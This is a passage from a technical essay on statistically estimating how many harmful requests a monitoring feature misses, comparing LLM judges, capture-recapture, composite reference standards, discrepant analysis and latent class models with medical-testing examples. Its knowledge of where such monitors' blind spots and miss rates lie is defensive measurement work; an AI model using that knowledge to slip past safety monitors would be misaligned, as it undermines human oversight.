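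| 99.25% | 1.28% | 47% |
| 99.5% | 1.55% | 39% |

A researcher who gets an implied recall of 136% can see that something is wrong, because recall can't exceed 100%, but 83% looks reasonable. Errors in the assumed sensitivity matter much less. Assuming 80% instead of 90% would give a recall of 53%, and assuming 100% would give 67%.

Published calibration sets are often far too small for a concept this rare. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used the Rogan-Gladen estimate with an LLM judge that looked for similar pairs among 65,704 pairs from human and AI peer reviews. The judge classified 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs correctly, which gave a specificity of 96.8%. If a researcher tested the judge in the running example on 94 texts without the concept, they would have a 39% chance of seeing no false positives. The specificity would then appear to be 100%, and the Staquet correction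 would leave the recall at 28.7%. They would have a 37% chance of seeing one false positive, which would give a recall of 65%. With two or more, the estimated prevalence would be negative.

To estimate recall to within 10 points either way, the researcher would need to test the judge on about 17,000 texts without the concept. Reading about 5,500 random silent texts would give the same accuracy without the judge. Having the judge read more texts wouldn't help, because it has already read the whole corpus and the uncertainty comes from the calibration set.

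Experiments on common outcomes support the same conclusion. Choi and colleagues had eight models judge one another's answers, giving 56 pairs of judge and judged model. Calibrating the judge would take fewer human labels than checking random answers directly in only 6 pairs on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which adds images. A judge's overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether calibrating it will save labels. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would take about four times as many human labels as direct checking. These comparisons also don't count the work of finding enough correct and incorrect answers for the calibration set.

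Lee and colleagues likewise found that none of seven judges would save labels on Chatbot Arena, although the strongest came close. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini would save labels. Better models may well do so more often. For a rare concept, though, the judge needs an extremely low false-positive rate, and the researcher still needs enough labels to show that the rate is low.

A judge's error rates on one dataset may not apply to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well one judge distinguished right from wrong biology answers from two models. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a useless one, was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. Using one calibration to compare two models' accuracy on biology could produce a confident result in the wrong direction. Fiedler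 also cites Greiner's earlier finding that a corrected estimate can have a larger typical error than the uncorrected one.

Fiedler recommends checking this measure of judge quality before trusting any correction, but that check is not enough for rare concepts. The judge in the running example scores 0.89, which looks excellent, yet a half-point error in its specificity makes the estimate useless. Comparing the judge's false-positive rate with the share of texts it flags is more informative. Dobi and colleagues report the LLM's raw figure when its false-positive rate is small, and consider a correction once that rate reaches about a tenth of the measured prevalence. In the running example, the false-positive rate is more than half of the measured prevalence.

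They estimate the LLM's error rates on examples drawn by the same random procedure as the main sample, because a convenient validation set may contain cases that are easier or harder than usual. For a monitor, a set of polite everyday questions would probably make the judge's specificity look too high, because ordinary traffic also includes crime fiction and computer security questions, which could easily produce more false positives.

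Another solution is to apply the correction only where the concept is common. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026) looks for documented harm to pregnant women and fetuses in police reports of car crashes. About one report in a thousand would be relevant, so the study filters the reports and corrects the classifier's count only among those that pass, 78% of which are relevant.

The same approach works well for a feature's precision. The judge flags 5,415 of the 7,500 texts on which the feature fires, or 72.2%, and the Rogan-Gladen formula corrects this to 80%. If the researcher assumed a specificity of 98.5% or 99.5%, the estimate would stay within about 0.1 points of 80%. But the misses are all among the silent texts, where only 0.4% contain the concept, so a reliable precision estimate doesn't make the recall estimate more reliable.

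If people can label a random sample from the corpus itself, there are better ways to combine their labels with the judge's verdicts. Prediction-powered inference starts with the judge's positive rate and adds the average difference between the human labels and the judge's verdicts in the sample. According to Fiedler, *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that a refined version gives more precise estimates than Rogan-Gladen for yes-or-no labels. In Fiedler's own simulations, it was also more stable when the judge was poor. Lee and colleagues point out that it is biased if the labelled sample has a different prevalence from the corpus. A random sample from the corpus avoids this problem.

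### Having people confirm the judge's positives

False positives cause most of the error in the recall estimate, and people can remove them by reading the texts that the judge flags. In the invented corpus, they would find that 9,000 of the 18,900 flagged texts contain the concept. The feature fires on 5,400 of these 9,000, so the estimated recall is 60%. This calculation does not use the judge's error rates.

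The readers don't need to check every flagged text. A random sample of 2,000 would include about 950 that contain the concept, enough for a 95% interval of about plus or minus 3 points. With the same number of labels, sampling silent texts at random gave about plus or minus 17 points, and stratified sampling gave about plus or minus 8. The interval from flagged texts is narrower because nearly half of the texts people read contain the concept. It doesn't account for the possibility that these texts are unrepresentative.

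This method is a form of capture-recapture, which ecologists developed to count wild animals. They might catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. If 60% of the fish in a later catch have marks, the original catch probably took about 60% of all the fish in the lake. Here, the fish are the texts that contain the concept, the marked fish are the ones the feature fires on, and the judge provides the later catch.

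The same data give an estimate of the total number of texts that contain the concept. The feature finds 6,000 of them, the judge finds 9,000 and both find 5,400, so the total is

6,000 × 9,000 ÷ 5,400 = 10,000.

This is known as the Lincoln-Petersen estimate. It implies that 400 texts escaped both detectors, although nobody has seen any of them.

Medical researchers face this situation when they screen people for a disease with two tests and give a full examination only to those with a positive result. *Estimation of Test Sensitivity and Specificity* (Walter, 1999) considers how to estimate the tests' accuracy from such data. Nobody knows how many people with two negative results have the disease, so researchers usually estimate this number by assuming that the tests err independently.

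For a feature and a judge, the remaining assumption concerns only texts that contain the concept: the judge must find the feature's misses as often as it finds the feature's hits. In general, the method gives

estimated recall = true recall × (judge's sensitivity on the feature's hits ÷ judge's overall sensitivity).

Suppose the judge finds 95% of the 6,000 hits but only 82.5% of the 4,000 misses. It still finds 9,000 texts, but the feature fires on 5,700 of them, so the estimated recall is 63% instead of the true 60%. The estimate is probably usually too high, because the feature and the judge both detect blunt requests easily and may both miss disguised ones. If the judge were better at finding the feature's misses than its hits, the estimate would be too low.

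A more sensitive judge limits how much recall can be overestimated. With a sensitivity of 90%, the estimated recall is at most 67%, which happens when the judge finds all 6,000 hits and only 3,000 of the misses. With a sensitivity of 60%, the estimate could reach 100%, because the judge could find all the hits and none of the misses. A researcher who plans to have people confirm the judge's positives should therefore make the judge lenient, even if that gives people more false positives to read. When nobody checks the verdicts, a strict judge is usually better.

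Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture-recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, found that medical data often contradict the assumption of independent errors. They proposed estimates that allow the two tests to be associated, provided the association is equally strong among people with and without the disease. In several studies where everyone had a full examination, these estimates did better than the older ones. For texts, the association among those without the concept would be fairly easy to measure, but there is little reason to expect it to be as strong as the association among those with the concept. A feature and a judge may share misses because some requests are disguised, and share false alarms because some harmless texts use alarming words.

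A random sample can make the assumption true by design. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) discusses studies that add a random sample to an existing set of reported cases. In its example, hospitals in Atlanta had reported which breast cancer patients had a recurrence, and reviewers checked the medical records of 200 patients chosen at random. Whether a patient was in the random sample did not depend on whether a hospital had reported a recurrence.

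For a feature, such a sample would replace the judge as the later catch. However, 2,500 random texts would contain only about 25 with the concept, giving an interval of about plus or minus 19 points. It is usually better to keep the judge and have people also read a random sample of the texts that neither the judge nor the feature flags. They may find texts with the concept whose existence capture-recapture could only infer. In the invented corpus, 400 of the roughly 979,000 unflagged texts contain the concept, or about one in 2,450, so a sample of a few thousand would reveal only a gross failure of the assumption.

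## Combining several judges by a fixed rule

A second LLM judge can do some of the work of people who check the first judge's positives. If their false positives are unrelated, the two judges will rarely both flag a text that lacks the concept, so most texts that both flag will contain it. Epidemiologists use the term "composite reference standard" for a reference that combines several imperfect detectors by a fixed rule. Alonzo and Pepe formalized the method in their work on chlamydia tests, but other researchers had already used such rules for chlamydia and whooping cough.

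Under the "any" rule, a text counts as containing the concept if at least one judge flags it. The "all" rule requires every judge to flag it, and the majority rule requires more than half of them. A rule can also give some judges more weight. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) describes a study of whether patients were taking their tuberculosis medicine. A positive urine test earned two points, while hospital records, the patient's own report and being seen taking the tablets earned one each. Patients needed three points to count as taking the medicine.

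If the judges' errors are conditionally independent, two judges with sensitivities Se₁ and Se₂ and specificities Sp₁ and Sp₂ give these composites:

- **"Any" rule:** sensitivity = 1 − (1 − Se₁)(1 − Se₂), specificity = Sp₁ × Sp₂.
- **"All" rule:** sensitivity = Se₁ × Se₂, specificity = 1 − (1 − Sp₁)(1 − Sp₂).

The "any" rule misses a text only if both judges miss it, but it includes the false positives of both. The "all" rule gives a false positive only if both judges do, but it misses every text that either judge misses. Each further judge adds another factor to each product. For a majority of three equally good judges, each with sensitivity Se, the composite's sensitivity is 3Se² − 2Se³. Replacing Se with the judges' false-positive rate gives the composite's false-positive rate.

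### Two judges in the running example

Suppose two judges read the invented corpus, each with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%. Suppose also that each judge's errors are independent of the other's and of the feature's.

| Verdicts | Texts | Contain the concept | Feature fires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 8,199 | 8,100 | 4,860 |
| Only the first flags | 10,701 | 900 | 555 |
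| Only the second flags | 10,701 | 900 | 555 |
| Neither flags | 970,399 | 100 | 1,530 |

The feature's true recall is 60%. Under the "any" rule, 29,601 texts count as containing the concept and the feature fires on 5,970 of them, so its apparent recall is 20.2%. Under the "all" rule, it fires on 4,860 of 8,199 such texts, for an apparent recall of 59.3%.

| Rule | Composite's sensitivity | False positives | Apparent recall |
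|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 90% | 9,900 | 28.7% |
| Any of two | 99% | 19,701 | 20.2% |
| Any of three | 99.9% | 29,404 | 15.3% |
| Both of two | 81% | 99 | 59.3% |
| Two of three | 97.2% | 295 | 58.2% |
| All three | 72.9% | 1 | 60.0% |

Adding judges under the "any" rule makes the estimate worse, even though the composite finds more of the texts that contain the concept. Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues (2015) derived the same result algebraically for medical tests in *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies*. Each added test raises the composite's sensitivity and lowers its specificity, unless every test has perfect specificity. They concluded that such a composite may be no better than a single imperfect test.

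The "all" rule also requires less judging than the "any" rule, because the second judge has to read only the 18,900 texts that the first one flagged, rather than the other 981,100.

### Why rare concepts favour strict rules

Subtil and colleagues point out that a composite can be treated as one imperfect judge with its own sensitivity and specificity, so the approximation for a single judge still holds if the composite's precision replaces the judge's. As the concept gets rarer, a lenient rule's precision falls furthest because it has the most false positives.

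| Prevalence | Any of two | Two of three | Both of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 57% | 60% | 60% |
| 1% | 20% | 58% | 59% |
| 0.1% | 3% | 46% | 53% |

The feature and the judges are equally good in every row. For this reason, Dendukuri and colleagues (2018) warn in *Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* that composite-based estimates may not be comparable between studies. In one of their examples, a child with suspected tuberculosis counts as having the disease if any of four tests is positive: a culture, a smear under the microscope, a chest X-ray or a skin test. This rule finds more cases than culture alone, but it also includes the false positives of all four tests.

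The "any" rule suited chlamydia testing because Alonzo and Pepe expected the DNA test, like culture, to have very few false positives. In the running example, an LLM judge would need a specificity of about 99.95% for the rule to suit it similarly well. Two judges with that specificity would give an apparent recall of about 55% under the "any" rule.

### What strict rules hide

The "all" rule relies on the judges' false positives being unrelated, but two LLM judges may well flag the same crime fiction and computer security questions. Suppose each judge still has a specificity of 99%, but both wrongly flag the same 0.5% of the texts without the concept. They then share 4,950 false positives instead of 99, and the apparent recall under the "all" rule falls from 59% to about 37%. Testing each judge separately wouldn't reveal the problem, because neither judge's own error rates have changed. Even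 if the judges shared only 7% of their false positives, the estimate would fall to about 55%.

A strict rule, like a strict judge, can cause spectrum bias. The feature in the running example fires on 90% of the 6,400 blunt requests but only about 7% of the 3,600 indirect ones. Suppose each judge finds 99% of the blunt requests and 74% of the indirect ones, still 90% overall. A rule that requires both judges to flag a request then keeps 98% of the blunt requests but only 55% of the indirect ones, so indirect requests are underrepresented in the reference and the apparent recall is 69%. Requiring a third judge of the same kind to agree would raise it to 74%.

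These two errors can partly cancel. If the judges shared the false positives described above and also found blunt requests more easily, the "all" rule would give 44%. The researcher could not tell from that figure which error was larger.

As with a single judge, a lenient rule is better if people check the texts it flags. They could read a random 2,000 of the roughly 29,500 texts that at least one judge flags, and about 660 would contain the concept. The feature's recall on those 660 would be about 61%, give or take 4 points.

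### Keeping the feature out of the rule

The feature under test must not be one of the detectors in the composite. If a text counted as positive only when the feature and both judges flagged it, the feature's recall would be 100% by definition. A majority vote is also circular, though less obviously. When the feature votes alongside the two independent judges, a text it fires on needs only one judge's vote to count as positive, while a text it doesn't fire on needs both. The apparent recall is then 64%, higher than under any of the rules that leave the feature out.

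This error is called incorporation bias. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, it is common when the reference is a doctor's judgement, because doctors often use the test under evaluation to reach a diagnosis. An LLM judge whose prompt marks the tokens on which the feature fired could cause the same bias. The reference can also include the test before the study begins. *Partial verification bias and incorporation bias affected accuracy estimates of diagnostic studies* simulates this for a protein already in the standard criteria for Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease.

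Fisman, Greer and colleagues (2009), in *Of gastro and the gold standard*, tested 189 stool specimens from outbreaks in Ontario for norovirus, a common cause of stomach upsets. They used three tests: a genetic test (PCR), an immunoassay and electron microscopy. They analysed the results with a composite and with latent class analysis. The composite counted a specimen as positive if microscopy was positive, or if PCR and the immunoassay were both positive.

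| Test | Sensitivity, composite | Sensitivity, latent class | Specificity, composite | Specificity, latent class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCR | 100% | 100% | 78% | 86% |
| Immunoassay | 97% | 86% | 96% | 93% |
| Microscopy | 20% | 18% | 100% | 100% |

Fisman and colleagues took the similar results as support for both methods, but every test they evaluated was also part of the composite. Microscopy could not have a false positive, because the rule counted all its positives as correct. PCR and the immunoassay could be counted as missing a specimen only if microscopy had found the virus in it, which happened in 14 specimens. About 70 specimens met the rule, so neither test's measured sensitivity could have been below about 80%.

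The immunoassay's miss rate was 3% with the composite and 14% with latent class analysis, which is a large difference. Latent class analysis isn't a reliable benchmark either, because it assumes that the three tests err independently. Still, the agreement between the two methods on PCR and microscopy is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Rechecking only the disagreements

Discrepant analysis is a popular way to save effort in which the result of the test under evaluation also counts toward the final decision. Researchers compare that test with an imperfect reference, accept the result when the two agree, and use another test, called the resolver, to decide the cases where they disagree.

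When the resolver is a single test, this is the same as a majority vote among all three tests. The first two form a majority when they agree, and the resolver breaks the tie when they don't. In the running example, using the second judge to settle disagreements between the feature and the first judge therefore gives the same 64% as the majority vote that included the feature.

Alonzo and Pepe also applied this method to their chlamydia data. They used the DNA test to classify the 10 specimens on which culture and the test under evaluation disagreed. The estimated sensitivity was 92%, or 24 of 26 infections, compared with 83% under the composite. The composite's figure is lower mainly because the DNA test was run on all 301 culture-negative specimens and detected two infections that both other tests had missed.

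The estimate depends heavily on how many infections of this kind are found. The sensitivity under the composite would have been 89% if the DNA test had found none among the 294 specimens that were negative on both tests, and 67% if it had found nine. Discrepant analysis does not retest these specimens.

Rechecking disagreements can only increase the agreement between the new test and the reference, even if the resolver is useless. In the running example, the feature and the first judge disagree on 15,570 texts. Settling each disagreement by coin toss would raise the feature's apparent recall from 28.7% to about 49%. This would be closer to the true recall only because the estimate from one judge was much too low.

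A perfect resolver doesn't remove the bias. Suppose a trusted reader checks all 15,570 disagreements. The reader finds the concept in 600 of the texts on which only the feature fired and in 3,600 of those that only the judge flagged. Adding the 5,415 texts on which feature and judge agreed gives

(5,415 + 600) ÷ (5,415 + 600 + 3,600) = 62.6%.

The calculation now includes the feature's hits that the judge missed, but not the 400 texts that both missed. A less sensitive judge makes this imbalance worse. With the strict judge from the previous section, which has a sensitivity of 60%, the number of texts that both miss would be 1,600 and the estimate would be 71%.

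The bias can be larger if the resolver makes the same mistakes as the feature. Suppose an LLM resolver confirms all 600 of the feature's extra hits but only half of the 3,600 misses that the first judge found, because the others are too indirect for it to recognise. Even if the resolver had no false positives, the estimated recall would be 77%.

Discrepant analysis is sometimes the most accurate option. Subtil and colleagues consider a test with a true sensitivity of 90% and two independent reference tests, each with a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 95%, at a prevalence of 10%. Their formulas give an apparent sensitivity of 94% for discrepant analysis, 85% for the "all" rule, 56% for one reference test and 49% for the "any" rule. Discrepant analysis comes closest to the true value, but its estimate is the only one that is too high. This is the more dangerous error, because a company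 that overestimates a monitor's recall would expect it to miss fewer harmful requests than it does.

Researchers who compare a feature with an LLM judge can also easily end up rechecking only the texts where the two disagree. These are the obvious texts to read, and reading them helps researchers find mistakes in the judge's prompt or learn what the feature misses. But correcting only those labels and then recalculating recall biases the estimate. Naaktgeboren and colleagues found a medical example in which observers rechecked heart scans only where two imaging methods disagreed, then described the result as an "enhanced reference standard".

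If the reader has already checked the disagreements, a simple partial remedy is to leave out the 600 hits that only the feature found, which gives 5,415 ÷ (5,415 + 3,600), or 60%. This is almost the capture-recapture estimate, and it needs the same assumption. A safer remedy is to check a random sample of the agreements too and weight the results accordingly. In the chlamydia data, Alonzo and Pepe found that retesting only half of the specimens negative on both tests would increase the standard error of sensitivity by just 15%. Misses are much rarer in the text corpus, so the sample would have to be far larger. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues report that some modified versions of discrepant analysis recheck a sample of agreements, but that researchers still need to establish whether this removes enough of the bias.

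When the trusted reader checks only the disagreements, the feature's estimated precision is 6,015 ÷ 7,500, or 80.2%, close to the true 80%. Alonzo and Pepe likewise found that discrepant analysis and their composite gave exactly the same precision.

### The case for an explicit rule

Despite these problems, anyone can see how a composite produces each verdict, which is not true of more sophisticated methods. Naaktgeboren and colleagues regard this transparency, and the reproducibility it allows, as the composite's main strength. Alonzo and Pepe prefer composites to latent class analysis partly because a composite defines the target explicitly. "The share of texts flagged by both judges on which the feature fires" has a clear meaning even if the judges are wrong. Another team using the same texts, prompts and model versions should get nearly the same answer.

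Such a figure can be useful for comparing two features for the same concept on the same corpus, provided neither shares more errors with the judges than the other. It is much less useful for estimating how many harmful requests a monitor misses. The 20% from the "any" rule and the 59% from the "all" rule are equally reproducible, so reproducibility doesn't show which is more accurate.

Choosing the rule is also subjective. Naaktgeboren and colleagues illustrate this with invented results for 100 patients tested for trichomoniasis, a sexually transmitted infection. When culture and microscopy are combined as the reference, the new test has a sensitivity of 89% under the "any" rule and 96% under the "all" rule. They recommend choosing the rule before the study and, if the choice is uncertain, planning to report how the results change under other rules. Choosing the rule in advance would also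 prevent a researcher from trying several rules on a feature and keeping the one that gives the highest recall.

They also recommend reporting the new test's results separately for every combination of reference results, as in the table of the two judges' verdicts above. This lets readers apply another rule and preserves information that the original rule discards. The "any" rule treats a text flagged by only one judge the same as a text flagged by both, although in the running example only 8% of texts flagged by one judge contain the concept, compared with 99% of those flagged by both. Dendukuri and colleagues object to composites mainly for ignoring this uncertainty, and recommend latent class models that estimate how likely each case is to be positive.

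## Latent class analysis with three or more detectors

A latent class model assigns each text a probability of containing the concept instead of a fixed label. It treats the true label as unobserved and estimates these probabilities, along with each detector's error rates, from how often the detectors agree. Unlike the corrections for a single judge, it needs no human labels or error rates measured elsewhere. In the running example, it recovers the true recall of 60%, but only because the detectors make errors independently.

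### Counting unknowns

The model assumes two kinds of text, those with the concept and those without. Let θ be the prevalence. For each detector, let φ be its sensitivity and ψ its false-positive rate (one minus specificity). Number the feature 1 and the two judges 2 and 3, so that φ₁ is the feature's recall. If errors are conditionally independent, the share of texts on which the feature fires, the first judge flags and the second judge does not is

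θ × φ₁ × φ₂ × (1 − φ₃) + (1 − θ) × ψ₁ × ψ₂ × (1 − ψ₃).

The other seven patterns of verdicts have similar equations. Solving all eight requires at least as many independent equations as unknowns. The pattern shares add up to 100%, so one equation follows from the other seven.

| Detectors | Unknowns | Patterns | Independent pattern shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
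| 4 | 9 | 16 | 15 |

*Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) uses this count to show that three is the smallest number of detectors that works in one population without further assumptions.

Two detectors are too few to estimate recall, even with unlimited data. In the invented corpus, the feature and one judge both respond to 5,415 texts, the feature alone to 2,085, the judge alone to 13,485, and neither to 979,015. Each row below reproduces all four counts exactly.

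| Feature's recall | Prevalence | Judge's sensitivity | Judge's specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28.7% | 2.6% | 72% | 100% |
| 60% | 1.0% | 90% | 99% |
| 100% | 0.6% | 90% | 98.6% |

Researchers who have only two detectors therefore have to add information. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) fitted a latent class model to two LLM classifiers that sorted code comments. The model's starting values came from 400 human labels, and its priors favoured accurate classifiers. Because many solutions fit equally well, the fitting procedure tends to stop at one near its starting values, so the human labels probably determined much of the result.

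Asking one judge the same question three times does not produce three independent detectors. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, Zhang and Martinez (2025) had each of seven open-weight models judge ten times whether an answer matched a reference answer. On the half-correct, half-incorrect part of their benchmark, the ten verdicts carried only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. When they fitted the standard model, which assumes independence, its 95% intervals for the false-positive rate missed the true rate in all 42 settings.

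### Solving for recall

With three detectors, the solution has a closed form. Pepe and Janes derived it because they thought even trained statisticians couldn't see how latent class analysis got from the raw data to the estimates. Their derivation starts from the pairwise associations between tests and takes only a few lines.

Write p for the share of texts that a detector flags and d for φ − ψ, which equals sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Among texts with the concept, the detector's flagging rate is above p by (1 − θ)d. Among the others, it is below p by θd. The covariance of two detectors is the share of texts that both flag, minus the product of their separate flagging rates. Under conditional independence, the covariance of detectors 1 and 2 is

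c₁₂ = θ × (1 − θ)²d₁d₂ + (1 − θ) × θ²d₁d₂ = θ(1 − θ)d₁d₂.

The other two pairs have the same form. Multiplying c₁₂ by c₁₃ and dividing by c₂₃ cancels the two judges' accuracies:

d₁² = c₁₂c₁₃ ÷ [c₂₃ × θ(1 − θ)].

This leaves prevalence, which requires the three-way association

t = p₁₂₃ − p₁p₂₃ − p₂p₁₃ − p₃p₁₂ + 2p₁p₂p₃,

where p₁₂₃ is the share of texts that all three detectors flag, p₂₃ the share that both judges flag, and so on. The same reasoning gives t = θ(1 − θ)(1 − 2θ)d₁d₂d₃. Dividing by the square root of the three covariances multiplied together removes all the accuracies:

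v = t ÷ √(c₁₂c₁₃c₂₃) = (1 − 2θ) ÷ √(θ(1 − θ)).

Solving for θ and then for recall gives

**θ = ½ × [1 − v ÷ √(v² + 4)] and recall = p₁ + (1 − θ)d₁.**

Pepe and Janes found it intriguing that prevalence depends only on how the three-way association compares with the pairwise ones, and said they had no intuitive explanation. One explanation is that v is the skewness of the unobserved true labels, which is zero when half the texts contain the concept and large when very few do.

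The table below splits the two judges' verdicts from the previous section by whether the feature fires. A researcher would see only the number of texts with each pattern. The last column comes from the fitted model.

| Feature | First judge | Second judge | Texts | Probability of the concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Flags | Flags | 4,860 | 99.997% |
| Fires | Flags | – | 555 | 97.3% |
| Fires | – | Flags | 555 | 97.3% |
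| Fires | – | – | 1,530 | 3.9% |
| – | Flags | Flags | 3,339 | 97.0% |
| – | Flags | – | 10,146 | 3.5% |
| – | – | Flags | 10,146 | 3.5% |
| – | – | – | 968,869 | 0.004% |

The feature fires on 0.75% of texts, and each judge flags 1.89%. The covariance between the feature and either judge is 0.005415 − 0.0075 × 0.0189 = 0.00527, and the covariance between the judges is 0.008199 − 0.0189² = 0.00784. The three-way association is 0.00460, so v is 9.85 and θ is 1.0%. This gives d₁² = 0.00527² ÷ (0.00784 × 0.0099), so d₁ is 0.598. Recall is therefore 0.0075 + 0.99 × 0.598 = 60%.

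The composite that required both judges to flag a text gave 59.3%, so the latent class model improves on it only slightly here. The improvement would be larger with weaker judges. If each had a specificity of 95%, the composite would give 46% and the model would still give 60%.

More than three detectors give more covariances than the solution needs. *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data* (Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger, 2014) combines all the pairs and triples by least squares, and proves that under independence the estimates approach the true values as the number of texts grows.

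### Fitting the model step by step

Most researchers fit the model with an algorithm that works for any number of detectors. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced it for patient records in which the true answer is unavailable. Among their data were five anaesthetists' ratings of patients' fitness for surgery. Expectation-maximisation (EM) alternates between estimating the truth and estimating the error rates:

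1. **Start with a guess.** A majority vote of the three detectors is a common choice. In the running example it gives a prevalence of 0.93%, a recall of 64.1% for the feature and a sensitivity of 94.0% for each judge.
2. **Expectation.** For each pattern, use Bayes' theorem and the current values to calculate the probability that a text contains the concept. For texts that both judges flag but on which the feature is silent, the first round gives 96.6%.
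3. **Maximisation.** Treat these probabilities as fractions of a text. Prevalence is the average probability over all texts. Recall is the sum of the probabilities where the feature fires, divided by the sum over all texts. The false-positive rates use one minus the probability in the same way.
4. **Repeat** the second and third steps until the values stop changing.

Dawid and Skene describe the method as slow but sure. The feature's estimated recall falls from 64.1% to 62.2% after one round, 61.3% after two and 60.8% after three. After ten rounds it is within 0.1 points of 60%.

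*Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) fits Dawid and Skene's model to LLM judges' yes-or-no verdicts and uses the resulting probabilities to measure how uncertain each item's label is. A researcher estimating recall can also use these probabilities to choose which texts to read. The obvious place to look for real misses is the 3,339 texts that both judges flag but the feature doesn't.

### Mirror-image solutions and bad starts

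Swapping the names of the two classes, known as label switching, does not change the pattern shares. The counts above fit equally well if 99% of texts contain the concept, the feature has a recall of 0.15% and each judge has a sensitivity of 1%. The closed-form solution avoids this ambiguity by assuming every d is positive, meaning each detector flags a larger share of the texts with the concept than of those without it.

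Jaffe and colleagues assume only that more than half of the detectors are better than chance. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* chooses the labelling that agrees better with majority votes. For a concept as rare as harmful requests, the wrong solution is easy to recognise because it gives an implausible prevalence, such as 99%.

The assumption that the judge is better than chance can still be false. Zhang and Martinez's model makes this assumption, but the judge was at or below chance in 7 of the 42 settings they tested. All seven used the harder part of the benchmark without the reference answer. In those settings, the model's probabilities ranked the items worse than random guessing would have.

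The fit also depends on its starting values. Jaffe and colleagues point out that EM guarantees only a local maximum, which is better than nearby solutions but may not be the best overall. If each detector starts with the same flagging rate in both classes, the first round gives every text the same probability and EM never separates the classes. Starting from a majority vote avoids this, and rerunning the fit from several other starting points is an easy way to check for a better solution. With three detectors, the researcher can also compare the result with the closed-form solution.

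None of this ensures that the two classes are "harmful request" and "everything else", so the objection from *Deciding what counts as a miss* that the target is undefined still applies.

### Using two corpora instead of a third detector

A researcher with only two detectors can get the missing equations from a second population. Hui and Walter (1980), in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, proposed giving the same two tests to people from two populations with different disease prevalences. They assumed that each test has the same error rates in both populations and that the two tests err independently. There are then six unknowns (two prevalences and four error rates) and six equations, because each population provides three independent pattern shares.

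The covariances again show why this works. The feature's firing rate differs between the two corpora by (θ₁ − θ₂)d for the feature, where θ₁ and θ₂ are now the two prevalences, and the judge's flagging rate differs by (θ₁ − θ₂)d for the judge. Dividing each corpus's covariance by the product of these differences leaves

θ₁(1 − θ₁) ÷ (θ₁ − θ₂)² and θ₂(1 − θ₂) ÷ (θ₁ − θ₂)².

These are two equations in two unknowns. If the prevalences are equal, the differences are zero and the method fails.

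Hui and Walter applied the method to results from two skin tests for tuberculosis, the Mantoux and the Tine, given to 555 people in a school district in the southern United States and 1,322 at a sanatorium in Missouri. The estimated prevalence was 2.7% in the school district and 71.7% at the sanatorium, and the estimated miss rates were 3.4% for the Mantoux and 3.1% for the Tine. Among 362 patients with tuberculosis confirmed by laboratory culture, the Mantoux had missed 3.0% and the Tine 3.3%.

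The agreement is good, but the 362 patients came from the same study as the sanatorium data, so the comparison doesn't show whether the tests miss the same share of infections among schoolchildren. Hui and Walter also considered independence most reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test, but both tests here were skin tests.

Slote and Lee (2024), in *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data*, applied the design to machine-learning classifiers with known error rates. In one experiment, two classifiers predicted from US census records whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year, and women and men served as the two populations. Slote and Lee trained the classifiers on different columns of the data to make their errors more independent. The estimated miss rates were 39% and 21%, but the true rates were 55% and 48%. The estimated false-positive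 rates were about 1% for both classifiers, but the true rates were 6% and 9%.

A second experiment, on 369 breast tumours, gave better results. All four true error rates fell within their 95% intervals, but neither true prevalence did. The estimate for one prevalence was 82%, while the true value was 64%.

Slote and Lee regard the results as promising for order-of-magnitude estimates and expect more iterations or better-trained classifiers to improve them. More iterations wouldn't help if the classifiers tended to overlook the same high earners or if their error rates differed between women and men. For a monitor, mistaking a miss rate of 48% for one of 21% would be a serious error.

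It is much harder to find two text corpora in which the feature has the same recall than two with different prevalences. Suppose a researcher pairs the invented corpus with a test set in which 20% of the texts are harmful requests, nearly all of them blunt. The feature's recall on this set is 90%, as it is for blunt requests in the invented corpus, and all the other error rates stay the same. With unlimited data, the method would put the feature's recall at 91% in both corpora, although its true recall on ordinary traffic is 60%. It would also put the prevalence on ordinary traffic at 0.66% and the judge's specificity at 98.7%, both believable values. With six unknowns, the method fits the six pattern shares exactly, so the researcher could not detect the mistake from the data.

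*Diagnosing diagnostic tests* (2005) found the same tendency in simulations. When a test's sensitivity differed between populations, the estimate was biased towards its sensitivity in the population with the higher prevalence, because that population supplied most of the positive cases. If the two populations are a harmful-request test set and ordinary traffic, the estimate is biased towards recall on the test set, when the aim is to measure recall on ordinary traffic.

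Splitting one corpus is safer if the parts contain similar kinds of request. A company might compare two groups of users who write in the same language and use the product in the same way, but make harmful requests at different rates. It could also split the corpus by whether a keyword rule matches, but the feature's recall would then be the same in both parts only if the rule's errors were independent of the feature's. The keyword rule would therefore be acting as a third detector.

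The two prevalences must also be far apart. With the feature and one judge from the running example, a 95% interval of plus or minus 10 points for recall would take about 1,700 texts from each corpus if the prevalences were 1% and 10%, and about 63,000 from each if they were 1% and 2%.

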